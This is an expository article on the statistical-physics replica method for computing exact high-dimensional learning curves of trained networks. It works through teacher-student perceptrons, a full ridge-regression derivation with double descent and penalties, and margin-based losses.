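# The replica method and trained neural networks: exact learning curves in high dimensions and what they say about generalisation

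## Learning curves, trained networks and the ideas borrowed from physics

The replica method is used to calculate averages in systems with very many parts whose interactions are partly random. Physicists devised it for spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which the forces between atoms vary randomly. Since the 1980s they have also applied it to machine learning, treating a network's adjustable weights like the atoms and the training data like the random forces. For certain models of networks and data, the method gives a trained network's error on new data, constants included, in the limit where the network and the data set are both very large.

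### Training error, test error and the teacher

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A network with one hidden layer takes an input x of d numbers, forms k weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d), with j running from 1 to k.

Each wⱼ is the vector of d weights for one hidden unit, k is the width, and the aⱼ are the output weights. Dividing by √d keeps the sums at a moderate size as d grows. With a single hidden unit, the network is a perceptron, the oldest model of this kind, if σ is the sign function, and ordinary linear regression if there is no nonlinearity.

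Training uses n examples, each an input x with its label y. A loss function, such as ½(y − f(x))², measures the mismatch between the label and the output f(x) on one example. The training loss is the sum of these losses, usually plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² that discourages large weights. Adding the penalty is called regularisation, and λ sets its strength. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the weights that minimise this total, which practitioners attempt with gradient descent. The training error is the average error on the n examples, and the test error is the expected error on a fresh example from the same distribution. The learning curve plots test error against n.

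Nobody can compute the test error on photographs or sentences from its definition, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of such data, so physicists work with synthetic data. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) describes a physics-style analysis as starting from a specific data distribution, a specific function that generates the labels, and a specific learning model with its training procedure. In the teacher-student model, a network with weights w*, the teacher, generates the labels. A second network, the student, trains on those labels without access to w*. The inputs are typically vectors of independent Gaussian numbers, and the student's architecture may differ from the teacher's.

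The perceptron shows why this set-up makes exact answers possible. Teacher and student each cut the space of inputs in two, along a plane at right angles to their weight vector, and they disagree only on inputs that fall between the two planes. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, read the test error off this picture: it equals θ/π, where θ is the angle between the weight vectors. If both vectors have length √d, the cosine of that angle is

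m = (1/d) Σᵢ wᵢ wᵢ*,

and the test error is arccos(m)/π. The number m is an overlap, also called an order parameter. An overlap of 0 gives an error of one half, no better than guessing. At 0.5 the error is one third, and at 0.9 about 0.14. However many weights the student has, they affect the test error only through m. For a linear teacher and student with squared error, the lengths of the vectors matter too, and the test error is (‖w*‖² − 2w·w* + ‖w‖²)/d.

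### Why the error settles to a fixed value

The overlap depends on the random training set, so two students with different training sets will have different test errors. The difference shrinks as d grows. Physicists call a quantity whose fluctuations shrink like this self-averaging, and mathematicians say that it concentrates. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, explain the idea with coin tosses. In N tosses, the number of heads X rarely differs from N/2 by much more than √N, so the fraction X/N approaches one half as N grows. The overlap is likewise an average over many coordinates. Training couples these coordinates, and the argument holds only if the coupling is weak. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, found that the simplest replica calculations depend on such weak coupling, since they assume that the weights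 are nearly uncorrelated and that the constraints imposed by different examples are too.

Some random quantities never concentrate around their mean. If X is the number of heads in N fair coin tosses, the mean of 2^X is (3/2)^N, while its typical value is near (√2)^N. At 100 tosses the mean is about 360 times the typical value, because rare outcomes with many heads dominate it. The logarithm of 2^X does concentrate, since it is X times a constant, and this is why physicists average logarithms.

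Concentration needs large d, but a fixed number of examples cannot determine an unlimited number of weights, so n must grow with d. In the proportional limit, both go to infinity while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed, and the learning curve becomes test error as a function of α. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) defends a fixed rate of growth on practical grounds, because it gives meaning to the error at half, twice or ten times as many examples as parameters, which is how experimenters already describe it. The paper also shows that the right scale depends on the problem. For example, a learner can identify a certain logical rule on d yes-or-no variables from about log₂ d examples, so on the proportional scale the error is zero at every α above zero.

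### Three uses of the word "proportional"

Authors use "proportional" for limits that differ in whether the width grows and how fast n grows, and results from one limit do not carry over to another.

| What grows | Weights in the hidden layer | Examples per hidden-layer weight |
|---|---|---|
| n in proportion to d, width fixed | k × d | stays finite (α/k) |
| n, d and the width, all in proportion | of order d² | shrinks to zero |
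| width in proportion to d, n in proportion to d² | of order d² | stays finite |

Cui's "proportional regime" has a fixed number of hidden units, whereas Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, uses "proportional scaling" for a limit where n, d and the number of features p grow together. The features are the quantities the model computes from the input before its final weighted sum. If training changes only the p output weights, the number of examples per trained weight stays fixed at n/p. If training also changes the hidden weights, about d examples must determine on the order of d² weights. In a wide network, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights only if n grows like d², which is the scaling used in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025). Whether a claim about wide networks learning good features "in the proportional limit"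 is true can therefore depend on which row of the table defines the limit.

### Sharp formulas and worst-case bounds

Learning theorists in computer science instead proved bounds that hold for every data distribution. The classical bound uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension D of a class of models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With high probability, and for all weights at once, the test error exceeds the training error by at most a term of order √(D/n). For the perceptron, D equals d, so this term is of order 1/√α.

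Such bounds can't be tightened much without losing their generality because, as Haussler and colleagues point out, every class of functions has some input distribution on which the error nearly matches the bound. On a particular distribution, the error may behave quite differently. For example, when a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 learns from a teacher of the same kind, the VC bound guarantees perfect learning once n is of order d^(3/2), which is on the order of a million examples for d = 10,000. For spherically symmetric inputs, a rigorous bound from Haussler and colleagues lowers this to 1.448d examples, or about 14,500. Replica calculations put the true threshold at 1.245d, in line with exhaustive computer searches on up to 32 weights. The error drops suddenly to zero at the threshold, a phase transition that a smooth curve of the form √(D/n) cannot reproduce.

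The Rademacher complexity gives a finer bound because it takes the input distribution into account, though the bound still covers every labelling rule. It measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, from near 0 for a fit no better than chance to 1 for a perfect fit. In *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) computed it with the replica method for Gaussian inputs and compared it with the test error of a student that learns from a teacher's labels. For the perceptron with continuous weights, the complexity is 1 up to α = 2, which makes the bound uninformative, and then falls as α^(−1/2). The student's error is far below the bound. The gap is larger for the committee machine, a network whose k hidden perceptrons vote on the label. Its bound falls as α^(−1/2) and its error as 1/α, so the bound becomes relatively looser with more data.

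A worst-case bound is useful for guarantees because it requires no knowledge of where the data came from, but it is a poor way to choose between two methods, since the method with the lower bound may have the higher error. A sharp formula can be used to compare the methods' errors, find the best λ or locate a phase transition, but only for the data distribution it assumes. Each kind of theory can also be used to check the other. Abbara and colleagues proved that the perceptron's Rademacher complexity must fall as α^(−1/2), so the simplest version of the replica calculation, which gives α^(−1/3), must be wrong in this case.

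### From one minimiser to a probability distribution

To derive a sharp formula, physicists replace the single best weight vector with a probability distribution over all weight vectors. The Boltzmann measure gives the weights w a probability density of

exp(−β L(w)) / Z,

where L is the training loss, β ≥ 0 is the inverse temperature, and the partition function Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the loss has no influence. As β grows, weights with a high loss become ever less likely.

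A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows this. Suppose there is a single example, x = 1, y = 2, and λ = 1. The training loss is ½(2 − w)² + ½w², which simplifies to (w − 1)² + 1, so the minimiser is w = 1 and the lowest loss is 1. The Boltzmann measure is a Gaussian centred on 1 with variance 1/(2β). Its standard deviation is 0.71 at β = 1, 0.071 at β = 100 and 0.0071 at β = 10,000, and it tends to zero as β → ∞, leaving all the probability at the minimiser.

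The partition function here is Z = e^(−β) √(π/β). Dividing log Z by −β gives 1.017 at β = 100 and 1.0004 at β = 10,000, which approaches the lowest loss without solving for the minimiser. Log Z also gives other averages. If a small multiple of a quantity is added to the exponent, the rate at which log Z changes with that multiple is the quantity's average. With many weights, Z behaves like 2^X in the coin example, so the central object is the free entropy, the average of log Z over random training sets divided by the dimension. The free energy is the free entropy divided by −β. Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so the replica method averages powers Z^s instead, each of which describes s copies of the model with one shared training set. The result is a few equations for the overlaps between copies and between copy and teacher.

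If several weight vectors share the lowest loss, the measure spreads over all of them as β grows, so the prediction describes a typical minimiser. Gradient descent may not find a typical one. For small networks that classify random patterns, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, report that efficient algorithms reach rarer regions where solutions lie close together, rather than the most numerous solutions.

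### Minimiser, posterior and the best possible error

Bayesian statistics uses the same exponential to describe uncertainty about the weights. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data, and updates it to a posterior after seeing the examples. At β = 1, the bell curve above is the posterior for a Gaussian prior of variance 1 and label noise of variance 1. Its spread measures how uncertain the weight still is. Empirical risk minimisation corresponds to β going to infinity, where the curve narrows to a single point.

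When the prior and the noise model match those that generated the data, the average over the posterior has the lowest expected squared error of any method, as Loureiro explains. This is the Bayes-optimal error, and the loss minimiser's error is often higher. Suppose that the teacher's single weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the input x is 1, and the noise has variance 1. The regularised minimiser with λ = 1 is y/2, and its expected squared error in the weight is 0.50, the lowest for any λ. The posterior average, with the correct two-valued prior, is tanh(y), and its error is about 0.45. A single random draw from that posterior has exactly twice the optimal error, about 0.90.

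Physicists use the name "Nishimori line" for the matched case, in which the student's assumptions agree with the teacher. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) still uses the term. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest error that the information in the data allows, but reaching it may take an impractical amount of computation.

### From Gardner's calculation to the revival

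The line of work began in 1982, when John Hopfield proposed a network of N neurons that could store about 0.14N random patterns with a simple learning rule. In 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner studied how many patterns the best possible weights could store. She computed the volume of all weight vectors that store every pattern and found that, for continuous weights, it shrinks to zero at 2N patterns. Mézard rederived her results without replicas in 1989. By then researchers had moved from memorising random labels to learning a rule. In slides for a 2019 conference, the physicist Florent Krzakala credits the teacher-student scenario to papers of 1987 to 1989 by Carnevali and Patarnello, by Tishby, Levin and Solla, and by Gardner and Bernard Derrida. In the 1990s physicists extended the calculations to committee machines and derived equations for online learning, in which the network sees each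 example only once. They found abrupt transitions, which Cui describes as a compelling argument that a complete theory needed more than worst-case analysis.

Interest revived around 2018. Practitioners were training networks with enough weights to fit random labels, yet these networks did well on new data, and the standard bounds did not explain why. Rigorous proofs had also begun to confirm replica results, and in 2018 Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for the Bayes-optimal perceptron. Work on committee machines resumed the same year, Hastie and colleagues analysed least-squares fits with more weights than examples in 2019, and in 2020 Goldt and colleagues brought structured inputs into the teacher-student model. Deep networks remained difficult to analyse, and as late as 2023 Gabrié and colleagues wrote that replica computations apparently fall short of describing how general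 deep networks learn. Research on narrow networks has continued, for instance in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), while *Statistical physics of deep learning* analyses networks with several layers and a width comparable to the input dimension.

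## Ridge regression: the replica calculation step by step

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It is the simplest trained model for the replica calculation because every integral is Gaussian, and the answer can be checked against a separate, rigorous derivation. The physicists Anders Krogh and John Hertz used such models to study generalisation, and their 1991 paper *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* explained why the penalty, also called weight decay, often lowers the test error.

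The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher labels an input x with y = w*·x/√d plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and its weights satisfy ‖w*‖²/d = 1. The student outputs w·x/√d. Training minimises

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ/√d)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where i runs over the n = αd examples. On a fresh example, the student's expected squared error is σ² + ‖w − w*‖²/d. No student can avoid the σ², so the interesting part is the excess error

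E = ‖w − w*‖²/d = 1 − 2m + q,

with m = w·w*/d and q = ‖w‖²/d. A student with all weights at zero has an excess error of 1. The calculation has to find m and q for the weights that minimise L.

### Why the logarithm, and how to average it

Suppose that Z is a product of d independent factors, each 1 or 4 with equal chance. Its typical value is 2^d, since about half the factors are 4, but rare outcomes with more 4s raise its mean to 2.5^d. Rare data sets can inflate the mean of a partition function in the same way, so the calculation needs E log Z, where E denotes the average over training sets.

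The replica identity turns this average into an average of powers. For small s, Z^s = exp(s log Z) is close to 1 + s log Z, and therefore

E log Z = lim (E Z^s − 1)/s as s → 0.

The limit of (1/s) log E Z^s as s → 0 is also E log Z. In the toy example, E Z^s = ((1 + 4^s)/2)^d, so (E Z^s)^(1/s) falls from 2.5^d at s = 1 to about 2.05^d at s = 0.1 and about 2.005^d at s = 0.01, approaching the typical value of 2^d. Loureiro credits Edwards and Anderson with introducing the trick to the study of spin glasses in 1975.

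The identity is exact, but for a trained model physicists can compute E Z^s only when s is a whole number, since only then is Z^s a product of copies of Z. They derive a formula for s = 1, 2, 3, ... and then let s go to 0 in it as if it held for every real s. **This step is not rigorous**, because different functions can agree at every whole number. For example, adding sin(πs) to a formula changes none of its values at whole numbers but changes its slope at 0 by π. For ridge regression with λ > 0, the partition function is at most (2π/βλ)^(d/2), and the whole-number moments of a bounded random variable determine its distribution. Exact moments at a finite d would therefore remove the ambiguity, but the calculation gives only their leading behaviour for large d, which is not enough to remove it.

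### Copies that share one training set

The partition function is Z = ∫ dw exp(−βL(w)). For a whole number s, its power is an integral over s weight vectors, the replicas:

Z^s = ∫ dw¹ … dwˢ exp(−β Σₐ L(wᵃ)).

All s copies share the same training set. For a fixed training set, they are independent draws from the Boltzmann measure. Averaging over training sets makes them dependent, because weights that fit one copy's data also fit every other copy's. *Replica method for computational problems with randomness* describes the loss as a landscape. If the landscape has one deep well, all copies sit near the bottom and are very similar, whereas if it is flat, they spread out and have little in common.

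The average over the data comes next. The n examples are independent, so it is the nth power of the average over one example. On a random example, copy a makes the error

y − wᵃ·x/√d = (w* − wᵃ)·x/√d + noise.

With the weights held fixed, the s errors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance between those of copies a and b is

C(a,b) = 1 − m(a) − m(b) + Q(a,b) + σ²,

where m(a) = wᵃ·w*/d is the overlap of copy a with the teacher, and Q(a,b) = wᵃ·wᵇ/d is the overlap between two copies. The standard Gaussian integral then gives

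E exp(−(β/2) × sum of the squared errors) = det(I + βC)^(−1/2),

with I the identity matrix. For a single copy this is 1/√(1 + βC). No approximation has entered so far. The nd random inputs have dropped out, and the average depends on the weights only through their overlaps.

### Counting the weights behind each set of overlaps

It remains to integrate over the weights, which are still sd numbers. Since the data term depends only on overlaps, one can group weight vectors by their overlaps and ask how much volume each group occupies. Dirac delta functions do the grouping. A delta function is zero except where its argument vanishes, so inserting δ(dQ(a,b) − wᵃ·wᵇ) and integrating over Q(a,b) changes nothing, but turns Q(a,b) into a variable in its own right. Each delta function has a Fourier representation,

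δ(dQ − wᵃ·wᵇ) = (1/2π) ∫ dQ̂ exp(iQ̂(dQ − wᵃ·wᵇ)),

which introduces a conjugate variable Q̂ for every overlap. The inner product wᵃ·wᵇ is a sum over coordinates, so the integral over the weights now splits into d identical Gaussian integrals over s numbers each. In ridge regression the conjugate variables are easy to eliminate at large d, by setting the derivatives of the exponent with respect to them to zero. The volume of weights with given overlaps comes out, up to constants, as

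exp{(d/2) log det(Q − mmᵀ)},

where m stands for the column of the s teacher overlaps.

Geometry gives the same result for one copy. A weight vector with overlap m has a component of squared length dm² along the teacher. The remaining component is perpendicular to the teacher and has squared length d(Q − m²), so it can lie anywhere on a sphere whose size grows like (Q − m²)^(d/2).

Putting the pieces together,

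E Z^s ≈ ∫ dm dQ exp{d × [½ log det(Q − mmᵀ) − (βλ/2) Σₐ Q(a,a) − (α/2) log det(I + βC)]}.

Physicists call the first two terms entropic because they measure how many weights have the given overlaps, with large weights counting for less. The last term is energetic. It comes from the fit to the data and favours overlaps close to the teacher's. More examples increase α and therefore this term.

### The saddle point

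The exponent is d times a function of a few overlaps. When d is large, the point where that function is stationary dominates the integral, and all other values of the overlaps contribute exponentially less. This saddle-point method reduces an integral over sd weights to finding where the function's derivatives vanish.

**Here the calculation exchanges two limits without justification.** The replica identity requires taking s → 0 at finite d and then d → ∞, but the saddle point requires taking d → ∞ first, at integer s, and then s → 0. Loureiro identifies this exchange and the continuation in s as the two steps that further work cannot routinely make rigorous. Bordelon and colleagues warn about a third limit, β → ∞, which physicists also take whenever it is algebraically convenient.

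### Replica symmetry

For general s, nobody knows how to find the stationary point without guessing its form. The replica-symmetric ansatz is the simplest guess. The labels on the copies are arbitrary, so suppose that all copies look alike:

m(a) = m for every copy, Q(a,a) = q + v, and Q(a,b) = q for a ≠ b.

Then q is the overlap between two different copies, and v is the variance of a single weight under the Boltzmann measure. Replica symmetry is in general an assumption, and it fails in some of the perceptron problems of the next section. It is safe for ridge regression because L is quadratic with a single minimum, so each copy is the minimiser plus an independent Gaussian fluctuation. In high dimensions two independent fluctuations are almost at right angles, so the overlap between any two copies is the squared length of the minimiser divided by d. Loureiro notes that replica symmetry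 has been proved for convex problems generally, where the loss has no separate valleys.

The ansatz makes both determinants easy to compute because each matrix has a + c on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Such a matrix has the eigenvalue a + sc once and the eigenvalue a s − 1 times. Its log determinant is therefore s log a + log(1 + sc/a), which is approximately s(log a + c/a) for small s. In the entropic term, a = v and c = q − m². In the energetic term, a = 1 + βv and c = β(1 − 2m + q + σ²).

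### Taking s to zero and β to infinity

Everything in the exponent is now proportional to s. Dividing by s and letting it go to 0 gives the free entropy, up to a constant:

φ = ½ log v + (q − m²)/(2v) − (βλ/2)(q + v) − (α/2) log(1 + βv) − (αβ/2)(1 − 2m + q + σ²)/(1 + βv).

The overlaps are the values at which φ is stationary. They need not maximise it, although the saddle-point method normally uses a maximum. The number of distinct pairs of copies, s(s − 1)/2, is negative when s is between 0 and 1, so the optimisation over q reverses direction.

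Write V = βv. Setting the derivative of φ with respect to q to zero gives

V = 1/(λ + α/(1 + V)).

The derivative with respect to m gives

m = αV/(1 + V),

and the derivative with respect to v, after some cancellation, gives

q = m² + αV²(1 − 2m + q + σ²)/(1 + V)².

The last limit, β → ∞, leaves all three equations unchanged. The temperature has already dropped out of them because the Boltzmann measure for a squared loss is a Gaussian centred on the minimiser at every temperature. Raising β only narrows the Gaussian, with v = V/β. For other losses, Loureiro assumes the same scaling, with v shrinking like 1/β while m and q stay finite, and then solves a small minimisation problem inside the equations.

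### Reading the solution

The equation for V can be rearranged into the quadratic λV² + (λ + α − 1)V − 1 = 0, and the relevant solution is its positive root. For example, when α = 2, λ = 0.25 and σ² = 0.25, V is about 0.70, m and q are both about 0.825, and the excess error 1 − 2m + q is about 0.175.

The equations also show where the error comes from. Multiplying out the first one gives m = 1 − λV, so the student's weights along the teacher's direction are too small by the fraction λV. The remaining part, q − m², is random scatter at right angles to the teacher. With E = 1 − 2m + q, the third equation becomes

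E = (λV)² + g(E + σ²), where g = αV²/(1 + V)².

Label noise is only part of what causes the scatter. E appears on the right-hand side because every weight that the student has got wrong disturbs the outputs from which it must infer the others. An error in one weight acts as additional noise for the rest, and g measures how strongly that noise feeds back. Solving for E gives

E = ((λV)² + σ²g)/(1 − g).

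The free energy also gives the training error. At the minimum, the mean squared error on the training examples is (E + σ²)/(1 + V)², which is the test error divided by (1 + V)². In the example above, the training error is about 0.15 and the test error is 0.43. V therefore measures how strongly the fit adjusts to each individual training example. *Large deviations for linear regressions* (Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues, 2026), which works through the same calculation for several penalties, calls V the susceptibility.

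The overlap m is also the effective degrees of freedom of the fit divided by d. The effective degrees of freedom are roughly the number of weights that the data rather than the penalty determine. *A renormalization-group inspired lattice-based framework for piecewise generalized linear models* (2026) uses a replica calculation for ridge regression to argue that the effective degrees of freedom control generalisation.

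### The same formula from random matrices

Ridge regression has an explicit solution, which makes it possible to check the result without replicas. Let G = (1/d) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ be the d × d matrix that records how the training inputs vary. The minimiser is

ŵ = (G + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ/√d.

Subtracting w* leaves a shrinkage term, −λ(G + λI)⁻¹w*, and a noise term. If γ stands for an eigenvalue of G, the excess error becomes

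E = average over the eigenvalues of (λ² + σ²γ)/(γ + λ)².

The teacher's direction does not matter because the inputs have no preferred direction.

Random matrix theory supplies the eigenvalues. Define V this time as the average of 1/(γ + λ), which is the same quantity as before, since (G + λI)⁻¹/β is the covariance of the Boltzmann measure. Now single out one example x. Let A be the matrix (G + λI)⁻¹ built from the other n − 1 examples. Because x is independent of A, the number xᵀAx/d is close to the average eigenvalue of A, which is V. Putting the example back changes this number to V/(1 + V), by a standard formula for updating an inverse. Adding up over all n examples and dividing by d gives αV/(1 + V). The same sum is also the average of γ/(γ + λ), which is 1 − λV. So

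αV/(1 + V) = 1 − λV,

and this is the replica equation for V, rearranged. The two averages in E follow from V and its derivative with respect to λ, since the average of 1/(γ + λ)² is −dV/dλ. Substituting them reproduces the replica formula for E exactly.

The replica formula for ridge regression has been proved, although the replica derivation is not itself a proof. Mathematicians can control every kind of approximation the derivation uses. Loureiro lists rigorous treatments of ridge regression with uncorrelated inputs by Karoui in 2013 and Dicker in 2016, and an extension to correlated inputs by Dobriban and Wager in 2018. For the case without a penalty, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that doesn't need Gaussian inputs, only independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four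 finite moments.

Bartolucci and colleagues check the continuation in s itself. They set s = t/β and let β go to infinity, instead of sending s to 0 first, so that Z^s becomes exp(−t × lowest loss). This gives the whole distribution of the lowest loss over random training sets, where the usual limit gives only the average. Without a penalty, with noise of variance 1 and more examples than weights, they find that the average of exp(−t × lowest loss) behaves like (1 + t)^(−(n−d)/2). Textbook statistics gives exactly that expression, because twice the lowest loss is a sum of n − d squared independent Gaussians. In their simulations of 1.1 billion random data sets, with 300 weights and 400 examples each, the lowest loss also follows the predicted distribution far from its centre.

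Researchers rarely have checks this good for more complicated models, so they usually compare the replica formula with simulations and list what they have not proved. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) do this unusually explicitly in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*. They assume that the replica method is valid and that the overlaps and errors converge to their averages, and they rely partly on numerical evidence to justify replacing the model's features with Gaussian variables. They compare their curves with averages over 1,000 simulated runs at d = 100.

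### Without a penalty

As λ goes to 0, the solution depends on whether there are more examples than weights.

If α > 1, the quadratic reduces to (α − 1)V = 1, so V stays finite at 1/(α − 1). The shrinkage λV vanishes, and g = 1/α. The excess error is

E = σ²/(α − 1).

If α < 1, V grows without limit, but λV tends to 1 − α. Then g tends to α, and

E = (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α).

In the second case many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly, and the limit λ → 0 selects the shortest of them. Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent started from zero weights converges to the same vector, so the formula describes the result of plain training. They also explain the term 1 − α geometrically. The shortest solution lies in the space spanned by the n training inputs, and that space contains only a fraction n/d of a random teacher's squared length. The training data contain no information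 about the rest, so the student leaves it at zero.

The shortest solution therefore shrinks the teacher's weights by a factor of α, even without a penalty. Loureiro calls this self-induced regularisation. With abundant data, a penalty λ would shrink the weights by a factor of 1/(1 + λ/α). In the proportional limit, the factor is 1/(1 + ν), where ν = λ(1 + V)/α is larger than λ/α. As λ goes to 0 below the threshold, ν tends to (1 − α)/α rather than 0.

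With noiseless labels, the excess error falls linearly from 1 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1, and remains 0 for larger α. Krogh and Hertz (1992) found this transition from imperfect to perfect generalisation in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*. Noise changes the shape of the curve, as the table of excess errors for σ² = 0.25 shows.

| α | No penalty: unseen directions | No penalty: label noise | No penalty: total | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.25 |
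|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | diverges | diverges | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, more data makes the student worse between α = 0.5 and α = 1. The error falls from 1 to 0.75 at α = 0.5, grows without bound as α approaches 1, then falls again above α = 1. Between α = 0.75 and α = 1.25, the trained student does worse than one that always answers zero.

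### Why the error peaks at the interpolation threshold

The peak sits at the interpolation threshold, where the number of examples equals the number of weights. Exactly one weight vector then fits every label, noise included, so there is no other exact fit that might generalise better.

The eigenvalues of G show why this fit is so bad. A small eigenvalue γ belongs to a direction in which the training inputs barely vary. To fit a given amount of label noise along that direction, the student needs a very large weight, just as a line through two points close together can be very steep. Without a penalty, each direction with a nonzero eigenvalue contributes σ²/γ to the sum whose average is the excess error. For large d, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from (√α − 1)² to (√α + 1)² (the Marchenko-Pastur law). The lower end falls from about 0.17 at α = 2 to 0.0024 at α = 1.1 and exactly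 0 at α = 1, then rises to about 0.09 at α = 0.5.

The error therefore falls on both sides of the threshold, for different reasons. With more examples than weights, the data vary enough in every direction to average out the noise. When there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the shortest one spreads the noise thinly over many weights. Hastie and colleagues similarly find that adding weights with the data held fixed generally makes the shortest solution shorter, because it can distribute the same labels over more weights. The resulting second fall in the error is called double descent. It takes a different form when the model's size varies separately from the number of inputs, as it can in random-feature models.

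In the replica equations, the peak appears as feedback that diverges as the factor g approaches 1. This happens at α = 1, since g is α below the threshold and 1/α above it. At α = 1.1, g is about 0.91, and the feedback amplifies the noise variance of 0.25 tenfold, giving an excess error of 2.5.

### Why a penalty removes the peak

With a penalty, the noise contribution of a direction changes from σ²/γ to σ²γ/(γ + λ)², which never exceeds σ²/(4λ), however small γ gets. For a direction with γ = 0.01, the factor multiplying the noise variance drops from 100 to 0.15 at λ = 0.25. The student also keeps only γ/(γ + λ), or about 4%, of the teacher's weight in that direction. This shrinkage is worthwhile when the unpenalised weight would be almost entirely noise. At α = 1, the excess error is infinite without the penalty, while with λ = 0.25 its noise part is about 0.15 and its shrinkage part about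 0.24.

Even a small penalty lowers the peak considerably. At α = 1 and small λ, the excess error is close to σ²/(2√λ), so dividing the penalty by 100 raises the peak only tenfold. The table still shows a bump at λ = 0.01, with a height of about 1.2. Bordelon and colleagues compared the replica curves with experiments at d = 800 and mapped out when the bump occurs. The error falls steadily with more data if λ is large enough relative to σ². If λ is too small, the error falls, rises and falls again, or, when the noise is very strong, rises to a single peak and then falls.

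The best penalty in this model is λ = σ² at every α. If the teacher's weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1, the posterior is the Boltzmann measure with β = 1/σ² and λ = σ². Its average attains the Bayes-optimal error and coincides with the minimiser of L, so no other penalty gives a lower error. For this λ the replica equations give q = m, and the excess error simplifies to λV. The last column of the table lists these values, which fall steadily as α grows.

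In practice σ² is unknown, but Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests values on held-out examples, does as well in the limit as knowing the best value. They also found that the best penalty always beats no penalty when the inputs are independent. With correlated inputs, however, the best penalty can be zero if the teacher's weights lie mainly along the directions in which the inputs vary most and there are many more weights than examples. Ridge regression then does best when it fits the noisy labels perfectly.

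## The perceptron: classification, broken replica symmetry and proofs

A perceptron forms the same weighted sum as linear regression but outputs only its sign, so it sorts inputs into two classes. The teacher labels an input x with y = sign(w*·x/√d), without noise, and the student predicts sign(w·x/√d). The inputs are again independent Gaussian numbers, and ‖w*‖²/d = 1. Training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(uᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with uᵢ = yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d.

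The number uᵢ is the margin of example i. It is positive if the student classifies the example correctly, and its size measures how far the weighted sum is from changing sign. Common choices of ℓ are the squared loss ½(1 − u)², the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u), which support vector machines use.

### From the overlap to the test error

Only the direction of w affects the predictions, so the relevant overlap is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher,

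R = m/√q,

with m = w·w*/d and q = ‖w‖²/d as in ridge regression. On a fresh input, let s be the teacher's weighted sum, a Gaussian number of variance 1. The student's weighted sum, divided by √q, is then Rs + √(1 − R²) g, where g is another standard Gaussian, independent of s. All directions of the point (s, g) are equally likely, so the chance that the two signs differ is proportional to the angle between the weight vectors, as in the earlier picture of two planes:

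test error = arccos(R)/π.

At R = 0.9 the error is still about 14%. Reducing it to 1% requires R = 0.9995, because 1 − R shrinks as the square of the angle.

### Saddle-point equations for any loss

Changing the loss changes only one step of the replica calculation, the average over a single example. Under replica symmetry, the margins of all copies on that example have a common part ω, and each copy adds its own fluctuation of variance v = V/β. The average over the fluctuation is an integral of

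exp(−β [ℓ(x) + (x − ω)²/(2V)])

over x. As β → ∞, the smallest value of the bracket dominates the integral. The calculation therefore needs the proximal operator of the loss,

P(ω) = the x that minimises ℓ(x) + (x − ω)²/(2V).

P(ω) is the student's margin on an example after that example joins the training set, where ω is the margin the student would have if trained only on the other examples. The loss moves the margin towards lower values of ℓ, while the quadratic term, which represents the other examples and the penalty, keeps it close to ω. For the squared loss, P(ω) = (ω + V)/(1 + V), so training on the example divides the margin's distance from its target of 1 by 1 + V. The same factor separated training from test error in ridge regression.

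For the hinge loss, Huang and Yang (2020), in *Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning using margin based classification*, give the closed form

- P(ω) = ω if ω ≥ 1,
- P(ω) = 1 if 1 − V ≤ ω < 1,
- P(ω) = ω + V if ω < 1 − V.

An example whose margin is at least 1 has no influence. A margin slightly below 1 moves to exactly 1, and the margin of a badly misclassified example moves by V. For the logistic loss, the minimiser has no closed form, but Newton's method finds it quickly.

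The three equations for m, q and V come from Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*. With ω = m|s| + √(q − m²) g, and E denoting the average over s and g, they can be rearranged into

λVm = α E[|s| (P(ω) − ω)],

λV = 1 − α E[1 − P′(ω)],

q − m² = α E[(P(ω) − ω)²].

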